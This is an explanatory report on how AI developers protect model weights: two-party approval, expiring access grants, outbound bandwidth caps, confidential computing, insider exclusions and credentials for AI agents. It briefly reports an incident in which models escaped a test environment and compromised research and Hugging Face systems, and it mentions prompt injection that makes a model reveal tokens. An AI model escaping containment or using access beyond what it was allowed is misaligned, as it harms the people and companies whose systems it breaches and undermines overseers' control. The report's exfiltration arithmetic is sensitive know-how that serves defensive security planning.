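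*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that someone who runs a stolen model elsewhere escapes the company's monitoring and the filters that block dangerous requests. They can then question the model for as long as they like about, for example, how to make a biological weapon. Encrypting the stored weights helps, because a thief who copies the files also needs the key, but servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

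Time limits on access can therefore protect weights only by preventing the first copy. If an engineer has access for two hours and a thief can use it to copy the files in 13 minutes, revoking the access afterwards does not undo the theft.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic has argued for two-party approval since July 2023, when it called the practice necessary in its post *Frontier Model Security*. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" and to grant temporary access with as few permissions as possible.

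By May 2025, Anthropic was using such a system. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights, and leaves its security staff with less to monitor.

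This design meets the main objection to roles that users can activate alone, because malware on one laptop can't supply a colleague's approval. Any further benefit depends on details Anthropic doesn't give, including how long a grant lasts and whether the second person approves a specific command, as at Google, or only a period of access.

OpenAI described a similar system a year earlier in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). A service called AccessManager sends each access request to the approvers named in the company's policy. Access to storage that contains weights needs more than one person's approval, and grants for sensitive resources expire after a set time unless someone renews them. OpenAI doesn't say whether a renewal needs fresh approval. If engineers can renew their grants alone, they have something close to a standing privilege.

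AccessManager also tries to address roles that are too broad for the task. When an employee searches for a resource, a language model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests specific roles that would give access to it. The employee can reject a bad suggestion, and so can the approvers where the policy requires approval. The suggestions should help employees who ask for a broad role because they can't find a narrower one, but an intruder can ignore them.

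OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption, multifactor login, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights, but doesn't mention expiring access grants. The list is explicitly incomplete, so this omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped them.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had reconfigured its research systems to "reduce standing privileges", among other changes. The company was responding partly to an incident in which its own models escaped a test environment and, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announcement implies that some permanent access rights had remained in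 OpenAI's research systems for two years after the company described AccessManager. It doesn't specify how many there were or whether any covered weights.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval | In use in May 2025 | In use in 2024 and May 2026 |
| Grants that expire | In use in May 2025, length not given | In use in 2024, length not given; not mentioned in May 2026 |
| Login | Physical security key | Multifactor, type not given |
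| Limits on outgoing data | A cap on the rate, still preliminary in May 2025 | A list of permitted destinations in 2024; restricted by default in May 2026 |
| Exceptions | Some existed in May 2025, and the company was reducing them | Allowed in 2024 if other controls compensated |
| Number of people who can request access | Not given | Not given |

Exceptions to access rules could matter more than the rules themselves. If a company required two-party approval for 99 routes to the weights but exempted one old training script, an intruder would need only that script to reach the weights.

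### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are very large files, so they take longer to steal than a password database. Anthropic caps how fast data can leave the computing environments where its weights are stored. It describes the control as experimental and expects to eventually set the cap so low that an attacker who had compromised many of its other systems would still struggle to copy a model before being noticed. Unusual traffic can also trigger an alarm and be blocked.

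A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would be a one-terabyte file. The table shows how long it would take to transfer the file out at different speeds, and how much of it a thief could take during a two-hour access grant.

| Maximum outgoing speed | Time to send the whole file | Share sent in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 90% |
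| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0.9% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.09% |

Expiring grants become useful again if outbound bandwidth is capped low enough. Without a cap, a thief who could send data only during an engineer's two-hour grants would probably need just one. At 10 megabits per second, the thief would need 111, which would take more than a year at two grants a week.

The thief may be able to avoid this restriction by using one grant to copy the weights to a less protected folder in the same environment, then sending them out from there without another grant. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would finish within Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days. At 1 megabit per second, it would take 93 days, still less than the 122-day median for espionage. The company therefore also has to control copies made inside the environment and investigate small, steady flows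 of data as well as sudden large ones.

OpenAI's 2024 control allows its research environment to send data only to approved internet destinations. This blocks even slow transfers of weights to unapproved servers, but a thief could still send them to their own account on an approved service. A cap on transfer speed would slow that theft, so the two controls complement each other.

Neither control covers copies that a developer sends out deliberately. A company that serves its model from a cloud provider's data centres has to move the weights there, probably at high speed. Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent security controls, including role-based access and approval for model deployments. A thief might still find it easier to misuse the approved delivery route than to evade the cap.

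Anthropic also said it might eventually keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and called its bandwidth limits a step in that direction. By May 2026, early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments, mainly to test how much they would slow its work, and had begun putting the necessary controls into production. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not focused on the physical security they would also need.

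### Practices, commitments and outside checks

The approval systems described above are practices that companies can change without breaking a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, commits the company to "maintain or improve" the protections it introduced in May 2025, but allows the specifics to change. The policy's summary of those protections names several measures against misuse but refers to the security measures only as "noteworthy security controls". Anthropic could therefore replace two-party approval with something it considered equally strong without breaking this commitment. The company does promise to use its published risk reports to track and disclose noteworthy changes to the measures.

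Anthropic's plans for stronger security are weaker commitments, which its policy describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but the public version of its roadmap is redacted and doesn't include the list. Earlier versions of the policy promised specific safeguards regardless of what other developers did. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful developers paused to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

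OpenAI's framework describes current practice, and the company has a legal reason to keep it accurate. OpenAI (2026) presents it as an explanation of how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. However, a company could satisfy a promise of "multi-party approval" with two people who approve every request within seconds.

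Outsiders can verify little of this. Both companies hold general security certifications, including ISO 27001, for which an auditor examines how an organisation manages its security. These show that a security programme exists but give little information about who can read a particular model's weights. OpenAI said in 2024 that protecting weights was an unusual problem that would need custom controls on top of existing standards. It has also hired outside testers to attack its research environment, but did not publish their findings in that account.

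Anthropic has gone further and plans outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers will see a nearly complete version and publish their opinions. The policy requires a review if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for one. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but not whether they worked.

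Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because describing their defences helps attackers plan. They could still publish a few figures at little risk, such as the total hours of privileged access to weights each month, the share of access requests refused and the number of exceptions. Outsiders could then see whether access was really temporary without learning how to get it.

### Insiders who can request access

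Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard for a model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help people trying to build biological or similar weapons. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights, including those by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. The same month, the company narrowed the group of employees whose attempts the standard covers.

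Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) divides insiders by access. A "basic" insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has permanent access to them or "can request time-limited access", and the standard doesn't cover theft by such a person. Anthropic said the previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" and called the change a minor revision.

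The exclusion applies to anyone who can request access to the weights, so moving employees to just-in-time access doesn't bring them into the standard's scope. If a company replaced 200 engineers' permanent access with two-hour grants, their privilege-hours would fall dramatically, but all 200 would remain out of scope because they could still request access. Critics of dormant roles similarly treat the ability to request access as equivalent to having it. The exclusion means only that Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against these people, and two-party approval still makes theft harder for them.

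Anthropic claims to stop criminals from stealing model weights, but not engineers who can request access to them. Critics asked how it could claim the first without the second, since criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. The claims are compatible because a criminal who controls an engineer's laptop can't physically touch the security key and would struggle to write a convincing reason for access. If the criminal waits for the engineer to make a genuine request and then uses the open session, Anthropic depends on monitoring and limits on outgoing data.

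The critics also disputed who counts as an insider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, and some of their staff work close to machines that process the weights. One critic had assumed that "insider" meant Anthropic's own staff and expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, but estimated that a broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. The critic also argued that a determined team at a cloud company, with an executive's support, could probably extract weights from the machines, which would put Anthropic in breach of its promise to resist corporate spies.

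Anthropic's staff replied that the company applies the standard in every cloud environment, without exceptions. They said that large cloud providers design their systems so that even their own operators can't read customers' data. They understood the exclusion to mean people authorised to access the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic, though one of them could not explain why the policy referred to access to systems that process weights. If they are right, the excluded group is much smaller, but the standard then requires protection against data-centre staff, and outsiders can't test whether that protection works. The critic still doubted that current hardware could withstand someone with unlimited physical access.

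The July 2026 version of the policy recommends that once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use them to cause a catastrophe. The controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone. It plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, with a target date of January 1, 2027. These records could expose a dishonest engineer, but possibly only after the weights have been stolen.

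### RAND's security levels

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic lists *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, among the guidance it intends to follow where appropriate. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of the most capable state hacking groups, and level 5 those groups' top-priority operations. Anthropic's ASL-3 differs from RAND's level 3 because ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can request access. Google DeepMind also used RAND's levels to set security targets in its 2025 safety framework.

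RAND's level 3 benchmarks include multi-party authorisation and restricted interfaces, which let people work with a model without being able to copy its weights freely. RAND reports disagreement about whether developers should also cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens.

Reducing the number of people with access to the weights lowers the risk of compromise. Suppose each authorised person has a 1% chance per year of being compromised, meaning that they turn dishonest or lose control of their account, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised during the year is 99.3% with 500 people and 26% with 30. Small numbers still matter under two-party approval. If any two authorised people can approve each other's requests, the chance that at least two are compromised during the year is 96% with 500 people and under 4% with 30. The real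 risk is lower, because the two would have to be working for the same thief at the same time.

If a developer gives fewer people access to model weights, researchers who lose access may be unable to do work that requires the weights, or may press for exceptions. If there are few approvers, it is also more likely that all of them are asleep or busy when someone requests access. How far a developer can reduce the number of people with access therefore depends on how much work its staff can do through restricted interfaces.

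RAND also ties its levels to a model that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote to help federal agencies adopt "zero trust", the principle that a system should check all requests, even those from inside the network. The 2023 version of the model has four stages, and its entry on access management describes a steady move away from permanent rights.

| CISA's stage | How the organisation grants access | RAND level tied to it |
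|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Permanently, with periodic reviews | |
| Initial | For a limited time, with automated reviews | |
| Advanced | According to need and for a session, tailored to the action and resource | 3 |
| Optimal | Automatically, just in time and with just enough rights for each action | 4 |

A developer that followed both documents would therefore have to give up permanent access by level 3 and adopt full just-in-time access by level 4. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that models that could help well-resourced teams develop new biological or chemical weapons would probably need security roughly in line with level 4. It recommends about the same level for models that could automate AI research. In its own plan for the weapons threshold, however, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

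### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it that year. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of how it complies, and the framework's security headings closely follow the code's.

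Under the code, signatories should protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as outside thieves, with no exemption like Anthropic's for people who can request access. They should authorise only the people and software that need the weights, require multifactor login and audit the authorisations at least every six months. They may use other measures that achieve the same security goal.

An audit every six months is a very loose limit on how long access lasts. Someone whose project ends the day after an audit could keep standing access to the weights for almost six months, or about 4,380 privilege-hours, until the next one. An engineer who received two two-hour grants a week would hold 104 privilege-hours over the same period. The code therefore lets developers make access temporary but doesn't require it, much as NIST's SP 800-172 does for government contractors.

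## How could engineers and AI agents use weights without standing access?

Anthropic and OpenAI give people temporary access to weights, but for most work on a model, only a program needs to read the weight files. The program can do so under its own workload identity, and the person who started it sees only the results. This lets a company eliminate most human access grants instead of just shortening them.

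| Need | Must a person read the files? | How a job can do the work | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | No | A serving job loads the weights and answers requests | Questions and answers |
| Training it, or fine-tuning it on new examples | No | A training job reads the current weights and saves new ones | Progress figures, test scores and error messages |
| Studying its internals | Occasionally | An analysis job reads the weights, runs an experiment and returns the findings | Charts, statistics and small extracts |
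| Repairing a cluster of computers | Rarely | Maintenance software restarts a faulty machine or takes it out of service | Temperatures, error counts and other health readings |
| Copying the weights to another site | No | A transfer job sends encrypted files, and machines at the new site obtain the key | Confirmation that the copy matches the original |

People mostly need the weight files when existing tools can't diagnose a problem, such as a damaged saved copy of the weights. Researchers exploring a model's internals may also want to look at one set of numbers before deciding what to look at next. A job that stays open and answers one query at a time can usually handle this, but the company has to limit the size of the answers, or someone could request all the weights.

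Needing fewer grants also helps against intruders who wait for one. If an engineer needs raw access only about once a year, an intruder who controls the engineer's machine for 14 days has a 4% chance of encountering a grant, compared with 98% if the engineer needs two grants a week. At the once-a-year rate, an intruder who stays 122 days has a 28% chance. The intruder can still submit jobs in the engineer's name, so the job system needs its own limits.

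The same approach suits outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts and divides evaluators' access into six types, from sending queries to examining a model's internals. It lists seven security risks, including stolen credentials and access that persists. An evaluator who submits jobs doesn't need an account that can read the weight files, so the developer has no such account to close afterwards.

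### A researcher's day

Suppose a researcher wants to learn which parts of a model respond to questions about viruses. The company encrypts the weights, and no employee holds the key. The workday described below is hypothetical, but most of the components exist.

In the morning, the researcher writes the analysis code and tests it on a small public model, which needs no protection. At 10:00 a colleague reviews the code. The build system then signs the approved version, and the machines that handle the weights run only signed code.

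The job starts at 10:30. Its machine proves which hardware and software it is running, a credential broker gives the job an identity that lasts an hour, and a key service releases the decryption key to the machine. The job renews its identity every hour until it finishes at 14:00. Letting the identity expire wouldn't have been enough to stop the job, because a job doesn't need a credential to keep using weights it has already loaded. The company's software therefore has to end the job and clear the machine's memory.

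The job can return at most 10 megabytes, which is enough for charts but not for activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers for each word fragment, at two bytes each, 10 megabytes holds the activations for only 500 fragments. The researcher therefore leaves them in the protected environment and submits another job to analyse them there. The limit also helps if a careless reviewer misses code that hides pieces of the model in the results. A thief would need 100,000 jobs to extract a one-terabyte model this way.

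At 16:00 a job fails because a saved copy of the weights is damaged, and the repair tool can't fix it. The researcher requests raw access, and a colleague on another team approves a two-hour session on a machine inside the protected environment. The system records every command and deletes the working copy at 18:00. The researcher's laptop never holds the weights or the key.

### Releasing the key to a machine

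The key service depends on confidential computing, which means processing data in an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system can't read an enclave's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by Anthropic with an AI security company, describes how an enclave can obtain a model's key:

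1. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave.
2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair, and the hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs.
4. The service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back, so only that enclave can decrypt it.

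The program in the enclave can read everything, so someone has to check that it doesn't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend auditing its source code and confirming that the running program matches that code, for instance by rebuilding the program and comparing the two builds. They expect one well-designed program to load many models without frequent changes.

The design covers only running a model, not training, fine-tuning or research on a model's internals. Research code may change several times a day. A developer could deal with this by having a small, thoroughly reviewed program hold the weights, while experimental code runs outside it and receives only what that program allows.

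This arrangement still includes a powerful standing privilege if someone can permanently change the key service's rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and edits the rules to allow decryption. They compare three places to run the service:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but it is open to this attack.
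- A service on the developer's own machine avoids it, but the developer has to build that service securely and protect its connection to the cloud.
- A service inside the enclave keeps the key there permanently. RAND's top two security levels effectively require this, but it is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline until a job needs it. If jobs load the weights for a total of ten minutes a day, an intruder can reach the service less than 1% of the time. This adds little protection for a research cluster that starts jobs all day.

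The same process lets a developer send weights to a data centre it doesn't control. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the developer sends an encrypted model, and the key service releases the key only after checking the hardware and software. The data centre's operator can then run the model but not read it.

### Computers that nobody can log in to

Some cloud systems have no human logins. AWS says that under its Nitro design, no one can log in to the machines that run customers' virtual servers, or read those servers' memory. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed these claims, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite its report as outside verification.

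The restriction applies to AWS's staff, so an AI developer renting the machines could still let its own engineers log in to its virtual servers. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers who want to prevent this to remove all interactive access, make storage read-only and accept only authorised, logged commands.

Removing logins makes some repairs harder. AWS says its engineers occasionally can't diagnose a subtle fault on the machine where it occurred, so they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware.

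Apple went further with the servers that run AI models for its devices. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, these servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave a server. Staff have no emergency access that could expose users' data, even during an outage, because Apple considers it exceptionally difficult to limit what an administrator does with such access.

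Apple designed this system to protect users' data rather than its models, and the servers do one predictable kind of work. Code changes constantly on a research cluster, so engineers there would need to investigate unfamiliar faults more often. Serving a finished model is much closer to what Apple does, so a developer could start by removing logins from its serving machines, where that would be easier.

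### What confidential computing costs and leaves exposed

Confidential computing now works on the processors that run AI models. Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it reduced throughput on NVIDIA's H100 by 4–8%, with smaller losses for larger batches of requests.

The newer B200 does better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed running models by about 1–3% and training on eight processors by 10–13%, though poorly configured software lost 30–40%. With a 10–13% loss of speed, a 90-day training run would take 100 to 103 days. This is only a rough guide for frontier models, because developers train them on many machines and Asad and Grunseid tested one.

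They also measured only the protection's overhead, not whether it works. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its design stops a machine's administrator from reading the weights in memory or on disk. The design doesn't protect against faulty code inside the enclave, a compromised administrator of the key service, physical attacks, or side channels (indirect clues such as timing). RAND's top two levels call for enclaves that resist physical attack, so a developer aiming for those levels would need to protect the hardware further.

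### Why a time limit needs a data limit

Even with a good job system, a few people will sometimes need raw access. Suppose a model is one terabyte, a grant lasts two hours and the company caps outgoing data at 10 megabytes per second. The most that can leave during one grant is:

10 MB/s × 7,200 s = 72 GB

A full copy therefore takes 14 grants. Without the cap, a thief who can send 139 megabytes per second needs only one.

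If the company shortens its grants to one hour, the thief needs 28 of them. The theft still takes about 28 hours in total, but the thief has to return more often, and each return is another chance to catch the theft. If approvers and monitoring software together detect 20% of misused grants, a thief has an 80% chance of using one grant undetected but only a 4% chance of using 14 undetected.

The cap has to apply to the whole environment. If each machine had its own 10-megabyte allowance, a thief who controlled 14 machines could copy the whole model in one grant. A thief could also halve the file by rounding the model's weights from eight bits each to four. That would cut the grants needed from 14 to seven, though the copy might perform slightly worse.

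A cap also gives the company time to respond. In August 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity by its models. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. In that hour, a thief could take 36 gigabytes of the example model at the capped speed, or half the model at 139 megabytes per second.

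### Whose rights does an AI agent use?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model for the next step and carries it out, for example by running a command. Agents can write research code, start experiments and analyse the results, so they need credentials too.

Those credentials are also a target for other agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to several credentials used by the company's services during the July 2026 intrusion that helped prompt OpenAI to reduce standing privileges.

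The simplest arrangement is to let an agent use its researcher's login, but the agent can then do everything the researcher can. It might approve another agent's request, which would defeat two-party approval unless approvers had to touch a physical key. The log also wouldn't show whether the researcher or the agent had acted.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It proposes giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. When an agent acts for someone, its access token would name both the agent and the user. A service could then let a researcher delete an experiment but refuse the same request from the researcher's agent.

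Under the draft, the language model must never have access to the credentials. The software around the model holds them and uses them to make requests. Otherwise, an attacker could make the model reveal a token by hiding instructions in a document it reads. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, describes a vault that serves the same purpose. The agent gives the vault a reference to a credential, and the vault either makes the request itself or returns a token that works only for that request.

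An agent that runs experiments on weights needs permission to submit jobs, not to read the weights itself. The jobs read the weights under their own identities and have the same output limits as the researcher's jobs.

### Runs that outlast their credentials

Suppose the researcher has an agent compare training settings from 18:00 on Friday to 09:00 on Monday. If its tokens last an hour, it needs 63 of them. The researcher could approve each one by phone, but would probably soon stop reading the requests. If the agent could renew its tokens indefinitely, it would have a standing privilege. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) covers both problems, which it calls consent fatigue and durable delegated authority.

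*AI Identity* traces the problem to the assumption, built into systems such as OAuth, that a person is involved around the time of a request. An agent may act long after any human involvement and use several services for one task.

A company can set separate limits on the grant and the token. For example, a researcher approves an agent for one experiment, with a fixed computing budget, until Monday at 09:00. The broker issues one-hour tokens until then, unless someone revokes the grant. Revocation cuts off the agent within an hour, although the company must stop any running jobs separately. An intruder who takes over the agent could misuse its access all weekend, but only for that experiment.

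The agent may also need something the researcher didn't approve. Kasselman and colleagues suggest a protocol that sends an approval request to the user's phone, but they say it isn't well suited to requests made in the middle of a run and may need further design work. They also warn that clicking "yes" in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the service that issues tokens has to record the approval and grant the access. For most experiments, the agent could leave the blocked step until Monday.

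### Narrowing a token to one action

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, which should receive only the rights it needs. One way to do this is with a macaroon, a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. The issuer starts with a secret key, *k*, and each restriction produces a new signature:

s₀ = H(k, token number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "evaluation job 17 only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "until 15:00")

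H is a keyed hash, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The first agent has s₀, adds the job restriction and passes on only s₁. The second agent can add a time limit to get s₂, but it can't recover s₀ to remove the first restriction. The service that receives the token knows *k*, so it can check the token by repeating the calculation. A basic macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals one can use it within its restrictions.

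The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CAPMAS, which combines macaroons with software that chooses rights to suit the task. *AIP* (2026) proposes signed tokens that apply to a particular request and record who delegated the rights. It argues that agents' identities need seven properties and that no existing approach it surveyed has more than four.

A transaction token is narrower still, covering only a single transaction and its details. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that a service exchange an agent's general access token for a transaction token. Someone who finds the new token in a log can't use it for a different action or change the transaction's details. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes that the token identify both the agent and the person or system it acts for.

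*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that makes changes on an agent's behalf, so the agent never holds a credential for making them. The agent proposes a specific change, and a separate system checks it and issues a signed certificate. The broker confirms that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate hasn't been used or revoked, and that conditions haven't changed since approval. It then creates a short-lived credential for that action and makes the change.

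In an example from He and Yu, an agent gets approval to open a network port, but somebody shuts down that part of the network before the change happens. The broker, which makes changes on the agent's behalf, detects the difference and refuses the request. They built a prototype for AWS and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. It works only if the infrastructure rejects changes from everyone except the broker and separately controlled emergency accounts. One forgotten administrator key would let an agent bypass the broker. The broker will also carry out a harmful change if the checking system approves it.

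Revoking delegated rights can be complicated when agents share helpers. The survey describes VERA, a system in which an agent keeps its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If two research agents use the same helper and the company revokes one agent's delegation, the helper can keep working for the other. This is useful when one experiment ends, but if an intruder has taken over the helper, the company has to cut off the helper itself.

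Standards for agents are still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for views on a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. One question was whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The NIST paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST summarizes the comments on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page but has not yet published a draft project description. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a new version in September 2026.

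Companies can avoid the worst practices without waiting for these standards. NIST says that many of the weaknesses in how organisations now manage agents' access have existed in identity systems for decades.

### Would these rules slow research?

The main objection is that researchers would spend too much time waiting. Suppose 20 researchers each change their code five times a day, and a colleague spends ten minutes reviewing each change. The reviews would take nearly 17 hours a day, about the full-time work of two people. Agents could produce far more changes, and hurried reviewers may approve them without reading them.

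OpenAI's experience supports the objection. The company said its stronger security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August 2026, many training and evaluation jobs for its newest models were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. But the changes also included stronger isolation and limits on internet access, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from reducing standing privileges. OpenAI was also rebuilding systems already in use, which probably cost more than designing them to meet these requirements from the start.

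A company can avoid most of the reviews by thoroughly checking the small program that holds the weights and strictly limiting what experiments can get from it. Researchers can then change their experimental code without a review each time. They can run early tests without restrictions by using public models.

Confidential computing disables the profiling tools that engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because those tools could leak protected data. Engineers can do much of this work on a model of the same size with random weights, since a model's speed depends mostly on its structure. But researchers who need to study the trained weights themselves will sometimes have to wait for a second person to approve raw access.
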